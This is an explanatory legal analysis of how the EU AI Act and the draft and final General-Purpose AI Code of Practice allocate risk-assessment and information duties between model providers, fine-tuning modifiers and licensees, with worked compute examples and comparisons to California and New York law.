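The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office another power to question some licensees. Under Article 75, the Office supervises AI systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act. Article 75a allows it to demand information from the providers of those systems, inspect their premises and order them to explain how the systems work. If a designated social network built A's model into its service, the AI Office could question the network directly when checking whether the system complies with the AI Act. The Office may use the answers only for the purposes of the AI Act, which seem to include assessing A's model, but A has no right to see them.

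The AI Office has the same powers over AI systems that a model provider, or another company in its group, builds on the provider's own model, but in that case the information is already within the group. Most other licensees answer to national market surveillance authorities.

A licensee can also approach the AI Office voluntarily. B could attach its own test results to a complaint about A under Article 89(2). But a complaint must allege an infringement, so B is unlikely to file one if it is on good terms with A and only has a surprising result to share.

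Suppose the AI Office asks A how many customers have connected its model to laboratory equipment, and A answers that only the customers know. Article 91 doesn't oblige the customers to supply the number. A's logs may contain it when customers use A's interface, but A may not know what customers who hold the weights have done. The Commission can fine A for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If A admits that it doesn't know, its answer is hardly misleading, but the Act doesn't define when an answer is incomplete.

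The AI Office could then evaluate A's model. Article 92 would give it access to the model but not to the customers' products, so it would have to reconstruct their tools, just as A would. It could also examine why A doesn't know. Article 55(1)(b) requires A to assess risks that may stem from the use of its model, and if A has made no serious attempt to find out about that use, the Commission may conclude that A has breached this duty. That finding is probably a greater danger to A than a fine for an incomplete answer.

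It's less clear whether the Commission could require A to add a reporting duty to its licences. Article 93(1)(a) allows it to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission can request measures that mitigate a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern". It might be easier for A to make a voluntary commitment. In talks with the AI Office, A could offer to collect information from its licensees, and the Commission could make the offer binding if it accepted this as a way to mitigate a systemic risk. The decision would still bind only A, which would have to bind its licensees by contract.

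### Does Article 55 imply a right to information?

A's lawyers could argue that Article 55 implicitly gives A a right to its licensees' information. The article requires A to assess risks from the model's "use" and to "keep track of" serious incidents. A can't do either well if everyone who knows the facts may refuse to share them, and EU courts prefer interpretations that make a provision effective. Recital 114 supports this argument, because it states that providers of models with systemic risk should monitor them after release and cooperate with relevant actors along the AI value chain.

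Article 56(2)(d) also supports this, and unlike a recital it is part of the binding text. It requires the AI Office and the AI Board to aim for codes of practice that take account of how systemic risks may emerge along the value chain. The legislature therefore knew that some risks would arise in other companies' products. But it left the details to codes that are voluntary for providers and don't bind licensees, which suggests that it did not mean to settle the matter in Article 55.

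A more basic difficulty is that Article 55 imposes duties only on providers, so if A sued B under it, A would be asking the court to create a new duty. Courts sometimes allow one company to enforce an EU regulation against another. In *Muñoz* (2002), the Court of Justice held that a grape trader must be able to sue a competitor in a civil court for breaking EU quality standards, but those standards already applied to the competitor.

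Recital 114 can't fill that gap. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and can't justify departing from the law's provisions. The recital also includes an expectation that the provider will cooperate, but no requirement that licensees do the same.

The Act's explicit duties also count against an implied one. Article 26(5) specifies who must report, to whom and when, and it exempts sensitive operational police data. Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets. An implied right to information under Article 55 would have no such limits unless a court invented them. It would also be unclear which licensees it covered, since a private person who chats with A's app is also a licensee. In July 2026, the legislature amended Article 25(4) to list AI models and introduced specific fines for breaching it, but added no duty for downstream companies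 to inform model providers. That omission is only limited evidence against an implied duty, because the Digital Omnibus was meant to simplify the Act's implementation, not to reconsider the division of duties.

A can also comply by analysing its own logs, testing the model with likely tools, refusing risky customers or writing reporting duties into its licences. A would most need an implied right for a model whose weights are already public, because it can't recall the copies or negotiate with everyone who holds one. But the right wouldn't help much there, as A often doesn't know who these people are.

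Commentators usually describe the duties of model providers without saying that providers can demand anything from licensees. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* summarises the general duties as transparency towards downstream users and regulators, and intellectual property obligations, but doesn't cover the additional duties for systemic risk. Teichmann (2026) discusses those in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. He argues that the duties to monitor models with systemic risk and report incidents imply that providers collect "telemetry data", meaning automatic records of how a model runs. On this reading, Article 55 obliges the provider to keep its own records but doesn't entitle it to the licensee's.

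Telemetry is of little use to a provider that has published its model's weights. Teichmann attributes the Act's lighter duties for open-source models to the provider's loss of control over their use, but models with systemic risk don't get that relief. Teichmann also proposes allocating duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Since B controls its agent's tools and human oversight, these principles could justify a duty for B to report to A. That would be a good argument for adding such a duty to the Act, but it doesn't show that the Act already contains one.

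An implied right therefore seems unlikely, although no court has ruled on the question yet. A national court might still read a duty to warn into a particular licence on grounds of good faith. That duty would come from national contract law, and its scope would depend on the licence and the country.

### California and New York

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI don't give developers a right to their customers' information either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.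 Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a licensee can inform the state, but SB 53 doesn't oblige it to inform either the state or the developer.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In both states, the deadline depends on what the developer itself has learned, so a developer doesn't miss it just because a customer did not report an incident. The EU's rule for high-risk systems is stricter because the deadline in Article 73 can start when the deployer notices an incident. The maker of the system therefore has a strong reason to require prompt reporting in its contracts.

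## When must a licensee evaluate systemic risk itself?

A licensee must assess systemic risk under Article 55 only if it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model. This can happen when it changes a model substantially or brings one into the EU against the developer's wishes.

The Act doesn't specify how much change is enough, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a test. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

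### The one-third test

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. It expects a modification of that size to alter the systemic risk in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee.

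The Commission chose a ratio because training on the same amount of text takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A fixed limit would therefore cover light changes to large models but not heavy changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet the test, but expected the number to grow.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the test applies only to those other than the original provider. When the original provider trains its own model further, the result remains the same model, and the provider must keep assessing it. It's less clear who counts as the modifier when company B fine-tunes company A's model through A's interface. The Commission treats control over the weights as an important factor, and A keeps that control here. If A counts as the modifier, A must itself assess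 the fine-tuned version.

The Commission doesn't appear to have revised the test in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to July 2026 in one passage and April 2026 in another, but the criteria it describes are those of July 2025. It mentions no change to the rules on modification in the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the guidelines' publication date as 18 July 2025.

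### Two training runs

Suppose A's model has 500 billion parameters and A trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

A third of A's training compute is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. B holds the weights and is choosing between a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 100 billion tokens, and one of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1.3 trillion tokens. If B knows A's figure, neither run makes B a provider.

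But A may have kept the figure secret. If B can't be expected to know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed value. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models, it's a third of 10^23.

| B's training run | Share of A's training compute | If B knows A's figure (limit 2 × 10^25) | If B can't know or estimate it (limit 3.3 × 10^24) |
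|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.5% | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.7% | Not a provider | Provider |

The guidelines assume in one example that an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 1,000 chips would take a week to complete B's small run and three months to complete its large run. They would take more than 15 months to reach a third of A's total.

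The large run changes the model in the same way whether or not A publishes its figure, but B becomes a provider if A doesn't publish it. The substitute limit is stricter whenever the original model used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the gap widens as that compute increases. B may also have no right to the figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources in the documentation that providers keep for the authorities, but not in the documentation they give to downstream companies.

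B can avoid the substitute limit by estimating A's training compute itself. It can read the number of parameters from the weights, so it mainly needs to know how much text A trained on. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. That is precise enough here, because B's large run stays below a third of A's compute as long as A used more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and A used five times that. But if A hasn't disclosed anything about how much training data it used, B may have only outside researchers' guesses, and the guidelines don't specify whether it can rely on those.

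If B trains on text that a model wrote for it, and that text isn't public, B must also include the computation used to generate it in its own total, even for the samples B discarded. Suppose B has A's model write the text and keeps one sample in ten. Writing a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. Each token B keeps therefore takes 6 + (10 × 2) = 26 operations per parameter instead of 6, and the small run grows from 3 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That's still below both limits, but keeping a smaller share of the samples could push it over the lower one.

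### How much must the modifier assess?

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. B would document what it changed, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data.

The duties are much broader if the original model carries systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so B must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out all the duties of Article 55. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* agrees with this reading. The Commission's FAQ, however, describes the duties for significant modifications as limited to documenting the changes and new training data, and does not mention an exception for systemic risk. B would be unwise to rely on the FAQ, because the guidelines specifically address this situation.

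### Bringing an excluded model into the EU

A company can also become a provider without training anything. Suppose company A supplies its model only outside the EU, and company B obtains it in Singapore, builds it into a product and sells the product in France. The Commission would normally treat A as the provider of a model on the EU market once B's product arrived there. But if A has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use in the EU, including as part of other companies' products, B becomes the model's provider instead.

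This outcome is harsher for B than the one-third test. There is no computing threshold, and B can't limit its duties to a modification because it hasn't made one. It seems to be responsible for the entire model, including documentation of training data it has never seen. B may also have broken A's terms by selling the product in France, which would make it harder to ask A for help. The exclusion protects A, but it may leave the EU with a product whose legal provider can't assess the model inside it.

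### The modifier needs the original provider's tests

Once B is a provider, it needs information from A. It would want to know which dangerous capabilities A found, how A brought them out and which safeguards failed in testing. Without A's results, B would have to repeat much of the work to find out what its own training had changed. The Act doesn't explicitly entitle B to those results. Signatories to the Code recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and modifiers, possibly through agreements to share information, but only in a recital.

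Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's Code, a signatory, including one that modifies a model, can compare its model with a "safe reference model". If its model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular systemic risk, some requirements do not apply, such as giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release.

To use A's model as the reference, B must meet three conditions:

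- A's model was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
- B has "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- B has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a signatory has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the signatory can access everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights. B doesn't have the weights if it fine-tunes through A's interface, and even if it downloads them, it may lack A's test results and details of the training. B could try to show sufficient visibility in another way, but it would have to justify this in its Model Report and leave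 a wider safety margin for what it doesn't know.

B must then show that its modified model is no riskier than A's. B must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm, and the model must not score higher than A's on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. This requirement is in tension with the one-third test, which makes B a provider because such a large modification probably changes the systemic risk. B may still be able to use the shortcut for some risks. For example, if B trains the model on medical texts, it may be able to use the shortcut for the risk of cyberattacks but not for the risk of biological weapons.

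The company that brought an excluded model into the EU probably can't use the shortcut. Its model is identical to A's, but A never placed the model on the EU market, so it had no reason to send the AI Office a Model Report.

B also depends on A after release. If A's model turns out to be unsafe and loses its status as a reference, B has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

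### Should the law regulate modifiers or original developers?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compared the two approaches a few months before the guidelines appeared. Its definition of a downstream developer includes companies that only add a scaffold, so it covers many licensees that the one-third test does not. Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the Code.

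The main argument for regulating modifiers is that the regulator can then act directly against a company that has made a model dangerous. If only A has duties, the regulator depends on A to notice the change and respond, which A often can't do once the weights are public. A could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the rules forbid A to do. Even a light duty to register would help regulators learn who is modifying which models. The paper's possible duties include reporting safety incidents to the original developer. Article 55 doesn't ensure that A receives such reports.

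But there are many modifiers. Williams and colleagues note that the platform Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Many modifiers are small, and the cost of compliance could drive them out of the market. They may also know too little about the original model to recognise a new risk. When the paper appeared, there were few verified cases of harm caused by a modified model, although harm is difficult to trace to a particular modification.

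Original developers are fewer and richer than the companies that modify their models, and some already test their models with scaffolds, limit fine-tuning or leave a safety buffer for later improvements. The law could require all original developers to take such precautions, to vet customers who want to modify a model, or to restrict modifications in their licences. The Code already requires signatories' safeguards to be sufficiently robust against attackers who fine-tune the model. But no developer can foresee every modification, and monitoring and access controls are impractical for models with open weights. Developers held responsible for their customers' changes may also ban useful modifications or store customers' data for longer than necessary.

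Williams and colleagues conclude that duties for original developers and voluntary guidance will be necessary, and that narrow rules for some modifiers may follow if these measures prove insufficient. They sketch a rule for modifiers of already regulated models who knowingly make significant changes to a model's safeguards, or who have other reasons to believe the modification could create an unacceptable risk. These modifiers would have to register, then show that they either hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or had dealt with it.

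Heavy use of computing power is just one warning sign in this proposal. As a possible starting point, the paper suggests a cutoff at 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original models, which would put the cutoff at 10^24 FLOP in the EU. B's large run would exceed this whether or not A disclosed its own figure. The small run wouldn't, but the rule would still cover B if it used that run to remove safeguards.

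The Commission's test would miss such a change, because removing a safeguard takes very little computation. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers cheaply undid a model's safety training while preserving most of its abilities, and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. Large gains in capability can also take little computation. In a 2023 study that the paper summarises, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning techniques typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The invented security-testing firm raised its model's score from 12 to 31 successes with tools alone, so it may have used no training compute.

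A company can also stop a training run just below the limit. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by classifying changes to an aircraft by their effect on properties such as weight, strength and reliability. A comparable rule for AI would require the modifier to test the modified model before knowing whether the rule applied. A company can, however, calculate computing power in advance. The Commission calls computing power an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities but defends it as the most suitable criterion for now. The one-third test seems to be better at identifying which companies can afford an evaluation than at identifying which modifications need one.

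In principle, the Commission could treat a company that uses little computing power to remove a model's safeguards as a provider, because the test in its guidelines is whether the systemic risk has changed significantly, and computing power is only an indicator of that. But the Commission says in its FAQ that companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third limit. A licensee that stays below the limit can therefore reasonably expect the Commission not to require it to evaluate the modified model.

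## Why did the Code of Practice drop compulsory licence terms?

For less than three months, the drafters of the Code planned to fill this gap by contract. Their second draft required certain providers to make licensees evaluate the model inside the licensees' own products. It also committed signatories to use and enforce licence terms requiring licensees to share evidence of systemic risk. The third draft replaced both duties with best efforts to cooperate, and the final text of July 2025 mentions agreements with licensees only as something that cooperation "may involve". The drafters gave flexibility as their main reason but left part of the change unexplained. A provider that sells only to other businesses may still need a reporting clause in its licences to do what the Code requires.

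### From an open question to a licence term

The first draft, which the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 November 2024, made the signatory responsible for testing, although outside evaluators could carry it out. It didn't require licensees to test anything. The signatory had to ensure that evaluations covered a system representative of the model's intended and foreseeable uses, and also one that revealed the model's greatest potential to pose systemic risks. Licences played only a small part in monitoring after release, where a provider that published its model's weights could consider checking whether users kept to the licence. However, the draft already suggested contract terms for copyright purposes, encouraging providers to supply a model only to companies that promised to stop it from repeatedly reproducing protected works.

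A company that builds its own chatbot has a representative system to test, but one that only publishes weights or sells to other businesses may not. The drafters asked how such providers could follow the testing rule, and the AI Office's survey on the first draft, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, repeated the question. Respondents had two weeks to reply and 500 characters to answer this question. The survey also asked how providers could monitor open-weight models without major side effects for users.

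The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), written by the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups, included compulsory licence terms in Measure 10.5. Part of the measure covered signatories that didn't use or integrate their model in any AI system of their own. Such a provider would have had to enforce licence terms requiring each licensee to evaluate the model in a system representative of the one it planned to run. The licensee would have had to test as rigorously as the provider did, with some allowance for its resources. The provider could have supplied scientific information and tools to help.

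That was a demanding standard. The same draft told signatories to aim for the quality of scientific peer review. For the most severe risks, it required them to put roughly as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as into their leading research projects outside safety. Few licensees have such projects, and the draft didn't specify how much less a small company could do.

Measure 10.5 would have affected few providers, however. On a literal reading, a provider would have been exempt from the licensing duty if it had even one AI system of its own that ran on the model. Large signatories of the final Code, such as Google and OpenAI, offer products that run on their own models. OpenAI could therefore have licensed a model to thousands of companies without requiring any of them to test it, as long as ChatGPT also used that model. The drafters presumably thought that such a provider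 could test its own product instead, but a chatbot isn't representative of an agent that scans networks for weaknesses.

Measure 10.12, on monitoring after release, applied more widely. Signatories committed to "making use of, and enforcing" licence agreements that required companies and other users to share key evidence about systemic risks in a way that preserved privacy. The commitment applied "especially" where logs, user feedback and other methods didn't give the provider enough information, which suggests that it wasn't confined to those cases. Providers could let private individuals choose whether to share. The measure covered only risks that the signatory was already investigating, so the licence term wouldn't necessarily have obliged a licensee to report a risk that the signatory had never thought of.

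The British trade body techUK (2025) published its summary of the next version on 11 March. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) made the provider responsible for testing again. Under Measure II.4.7, a provider with no AI systems of its own had to use best efforts to obtain information from licensees and downstream providers. This duty applied only if the provider couldn't otherwise learn enough to test its model rigorously and deal with the risks. Measure II.4.14, which replaced Measure 10.12, required best efforts to cooperate with licensees, downstream providers and end-users.

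The final text also omits the best-efforts clauses. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) deals with licensees mainly in Recital (e), where signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with them. Measure 3.5, on monitoring, lists 11 example methods, none of which is a contract with a licensee.

| Text | Testing the model in products | Getting information from licensees |
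|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | The signatory ensures that its own or outside evaluators test the model in representative systems (10.5) | The signatory sets up its own monitoring, with no specific duty to involve licensees (11.4) |
| Second draft, December 2024 | A signatory with no AI systems of its own enforces licence terms that make licensees test (10.5) | Signatories enforce licence terms that make licensees share key evidence, with a possible target of 50% (10.12) |
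| Third draft, March 2025 | The signatory tests, and uses best efforts to get information from licensees if it has no systems of its own and can't learn enough otherwise (II.4.7) | Best efforts to cooperate with licensees, with agreements as one option (II.4.14) |
| Final text, July 2025 | The signatory tests for the expected use, including integrations it knows of (Appendix 3.2) | "Appropriate" monitoring (3.5), agreements as a possible form of cooperation (Recital (e)), and integration details only as far as the signatory knows them (10.1) |

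Under the second draft, the invented security-testing firm would have had to share its agent's 31 successes on hacking tasks if the model's provider was already investigating the risk of cyberattacks. Under the third draft, if the provider couldn't get the information another way, it would have had to ask the firm for it, and the firm could have refused. The final Code doesn't specifically require the provider to ask.

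### Would half of all licensees have had something to report?

The second draft also proposed numerical targets, which the drafters called preliminary. The target for Measure 10.12 included having 50 percent of licensees report "actionable evidence" about the highest risk tiers.

Suppose A has 2,000 licensees, of which 40 have connected the model to hacking tools or laboratory equipment. The other 1,960 make spell checkers, shopping assistants and similar products. If the 40 report everything they know and nobody else reports, A's score is:

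40 / 2,000 = 2%

A's rival also has 2,000 licensees, including 40 risky ones. It learns nothing from those 40, but it persuades 1,000 makers of harmless products to fill in a form, and it classes the forms as actionable evidence:

1,000 / 2,000 = 50%

The rival meets the target and A misses it by a wide margin, although A has learned far more. A could also raise its score by dropping small customers that have nothing to report.

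The share of risky licensees that report would have been a more useful measure. It is 100 percent for A and zero for its rival. But a provider can calculate that share only if it knows which licensees have connected the model to risky tools. The drafters would have needed a simpler duty first, such as a short declaration from every business customer of the tools it has connected to the model.

In the third draft, the drafters removed all the numerical targets. They described the monitoring targets as inflexible and vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means meeting the wording of a target while defeating its purpose, as A's rival does. This was a reason to drop the number, but the drafters could have kept the licence terms without it.

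### What reasons did the drafters give?

The drafters wrote in the third draft's note on changes to Measure II.4.7 that they no longer made "information collection through licensing" mandatory, because they wanted to give signatories flexible options. They added in the note on Measure II.4.14 that signatories had no general duty to use any specific technique, such as logging or licensing. Signatories could choose methods that suited their capabilities, business model and the risk in question, as long as they respected EU law, including privacy law.

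The drafters presented this second change as a clarification. That is partly fair, because they had already written in a note to the second draft that they weren't prescribing a single monitoring technique. But the second draft also committed signatories to enforce licence agreements, which is hard to reconcile with that note. The drafters may not have noticed the conflict. They acknowledged at the time that they had focused on individual measures and hadn't yet made all the parts fit together.

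The note on Measure II.4.7 also describes the earlier rule inaccurately. It mentions only the collection of information, but Measure 10.5 had required licensees to test the model and had not required them to send the results to the provider. When the drafters removed this testing duty, they gave no reason for returning the testing to the provider.

The final text has no notes on changes, so it doesn't explain why the drafters removed the best-efforts clauses. They may have thought Recital (e) covered the point. In the third draft, they had marked a sentence about agreements with licensees for possible use in a recital.

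It's also hard to tell who asked for the change. The drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft. The AI Office had promised to keep answers to its first survey confidential, and only some organisations published their own comments. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs throughout the process. When the third draft came out, the European Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society and downstream industry to additional workshops. Providers may well have used their access to argue that they shouldn't have to police their customers, but there is no public record of this.

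The drafters may also have worried that too few companies would sign, although they didn't mention this. The Code is voluntary, and a compulsory reporting clause would give customers a reason to buy from a provider that hadn't signed. But if every signatory had to use the clause, B couldn't avoid it by switching from A to another signatory, and A could tell B that the Code required it. Under the final text, A has to defend the clause as its own decision, and B can point to a competitor that doesn't ask for it. Since most of the leading providers eventually signed, a common clause might have worked better than the drafters could have known in March 2025.

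### Should the Code cover what happens in products?

Some in the industry wanted a narrower Code overall. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the Code should cover only practices that a provider can carry out "exclusively at the model layer", meaning on the model itself and not in the products that contain it. The paper doesn't mention licences, but its proposals would have left little room for compulsory terms. Its concern for "highly regulated global customers" suggests that it came from a large supplier to businesses or a group representing such suppliers.

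According to the paper, the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems already cover risks in products, so the model provider's assessment should complement that work. Monitoring inside customers' products could threaten privacy and conflict with the rules that apply to those customers. The paper therefore proposes a more passive role for the model provider, which would receive reports from system providers and deployers, investigate them and act where appropriate.

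A good legal argument supports this division of labour. Article 55 binds the provider of a model, and the Code exists to help that provider show that it complies, so the Code would be an odd place to regulate the company that makes a shopping assistant. The provider also can't control how well its customers test their products, and the second draft would have made it responsible for that testing.

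But the high-risk rules, most of which don't apply yet, leave large gaps. They don't appear to cover the security-testing agent, and they rarely require anyone to report to the model provider. If A only investigates the reports it receives, it will learn little about customers that fix a problem without telling it or don't recognise one. Article 55 also requires A to look beyond the model itself and assess systemic risks that may stem from its use.

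The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also defended regulating models, but for a different reason. In a response to the third draft, its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that regulators set safety standards for the engine and don't certify each vehicle type that uses it. The comparison explains why it's efficient to fix a problem once in the model when thousands of products share it. It's less convincing as a reason to ignore the products. EU law does require approval of whole vehicle types, because an engine that is safe on a test bench can still end up in an unsafe car. Unlike an engine, a model also gains abilities from the tools around it.

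In the final text, Samwald and colleagues compromised between the two sides. Recital (b) limits the safety chapter to providers of models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems, much as the industry paper proposed. But under the same recital, the assessment should include, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. The provider therefore has to consider the products that use its model, although the word "foreseeable" often allows it to rely on general knowledge rather than facts about particular customers.

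### Open weights, small licensees and personal data

The second draft's first example of a company that would have to make licensees test its model was a provider that releases the model only as open source. Licence terms are hardest to enforce in this case, because anyone can download a copy without contacting the provider. The provider therefore can't check whether each user has tested the model in a representative system, and could have broken its commitment without being able to find out.

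This difficulty doesn't make open-weight models less risky. If A can't learn what people do with its model after release and can't recall the copies, it has more reason to test widely beforehand and leave a large safety margin. The drafters could have exempted published weights and kept the licence terms for named business customers, which A can contact and whose contracts it negotiates. They removed the duty for both and didn't explain why they rejected this narrower option.

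For small licensees, cost was the main problem. The final Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. Suppose 500 licensees build similar customer-service agents and each spends that long on one evaluation:

500 × 20 = 10,000 business days

If A instead sorts the agents into ten typical designs and tests one of each, it needs:

10 × 20 = 200 business days

A also has specialists, results from earlier models and a version of the model without safeguards, all of which B probably lacks. It makes sense for B to describe its product and for A to do the testing. The exception is a licensee like the security-testing firm, whose private tools A can't reproduce.

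The cost of testing is a strong argument against Measure 10.5, but a weaker one against the duty to share evidence in Measure 10.12. A licensee could list its tools and number of users in an afternoon. If the provider wanted more, it could pay for the work. The third draft already required appropriate pay for the outside experts and members of the public whom signatories consulted, but it had no similar rule for licensees.

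Business groups continued to complain about cost after the compulsory terms were dropped. The German industry federation BDI criticised costly reporting and compliance burdens, especially for industrial uses of AI, in *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In an open letter, twelve digital associations called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step and said its reporting obligations were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. These complaints came too late to explain why the drafters removed the licence terms in March, but they suggest that industry had larger worries than those terms.

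Privacy is a concern because B's evidence may include conversations with bank customers. The second draft already required licensees to share evidence in a privacy-preserving way, and the third required signatories to offer consumers an opt-in when asking them for information. But a list of tools, a test score or the number of users usually contains no personal data. Privacy is therefore a better reason to limit what a reporting clause covers, perhaps by excluding raw conversations, than to leave the clause out.

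### Did anyone defend the compulsory terms?

Several critics who wanted a stricter Code seem to have concentrated on other changes. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that belonged to three of the four working groups, argued that the third draft's requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". CAIDP listed among its main complaints that providers had to disclose little more than their contact details. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to object that the assessment of several risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

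The compulsory terms probably lacked natural supporters. Licensees would have done the extra work, and providers would have had to make demands on their own customers. Civil society groups would have gained little directly, because the evidence would have gone to the provider rather than the public.

The final Code nevertheless contains a good argument for agreeing on information duties in advance. In Recital (j), signatories recognise that they can't track serious incidents only in retrospect, because the relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten before they learn of the incident. Samwald and colleagues used this to justify processes within the signatory's own organisation, but it applies at least as well to licensees. If B deletes its agent's logs after a week, A can't get them in the second week, even if B is willing to help. A clause requiring B to keep certain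 records would solve this, but A has to add it before the incident happens.

### What must a provider that sells only to businesses still do?

Suppose a provider has signed the Code, sells no products of its own and supplies its model's weights to 30 companies under negotiated contracts. The Code's final text doesn't require the provider to include any particular term in those contracts, but several measures are hard to follow without information from the companies.

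Under Measure 7.2, A must state in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For example, A might write that the risk of biological weapons is acceptable as long as no customer connects the model to automated laboratory equipment. If a customer does so, A has grounds to update the report under Measure 7.6, so it needs some way to find out whether any customer has made such a connection.

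Measure 3.5 requires A to monitor the model for this purpose, among others. The monitoring must gather information relevant to whether the risk could have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A must also take the 11 example methods into account, but it doesn't have to use all of them, and many would reveal little about its customers:

- End-users normally send their feedback to A's customers and not to A.
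- A can't log inputs and outputs on servers that belong to other companies.
- Public forums and software repositories rarely reveal how a confidential product works.
- Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, can uncover weaknesses in the model but not the way a customer uses it.
- Reporting channels help only if customers choose to use them.

Measure 3.5 specifically requires signatories that provide or deploy AI systems based on their own model to include those systems in their monitoring. A has no such systems, so it has fewer specific monitoring duties than signatories that do, even though it depends more on other companies for information.

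However, A must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. A may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as those on user data and responsible disclosure of flaws. These evaluators may discover a dangerous ability that A missed, but they can't tell A which of its customers has connected the model to laboratory equipment.

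Measure 10.1 does not limit what A must try to find out under Measure 3.5. It requires a description of the model's integrations only "insofar as" A is aware of them, but that qualification applies to the documents A keeps for the AI Office.

### When does "appropriate" monitoring need a licence term?

The trade association Bitkom (2025) welcomed the final Code as simpler than the early drafts and closer to the text of the Act, but criticised its duties to carry out checks as extensive and vaguely worded. Measure 3.5, for example, requires "appropriate" monitoring. The glossary Samwald and colleagues attached to the Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Whether a licence term meets that definition depends largely on how the provider supplies its model.

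For A and its 30 customers, a reporting clause is suitable because A knows every customer and negotiates every contract. It's also likely to be necessary, since A has few other ways to learn about changes in its customers' products. A could try a voluntary questionnaire first. A wouldn't need the clause if all 30 customers answered fully, but would need it if those with the riskiest products stopped answering.

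A provider that runs the model on its own servers and keeps logs might need a clause only for what the logs don't show, such as incidents and customers' own test results. A provider has more reason to include a clause if it has agreed not to store prompts and outputs, or if it sells through a cloud company.

A reporting clause may not be suitable when a provider publishes the weights for anyone to download, because the provider often can't identify the people the clause binds. The final wording is more sensible here than the second draft because it favours licence terms where they are likely to work and doesn't make a provider act as if it could enforce them against unknown users.

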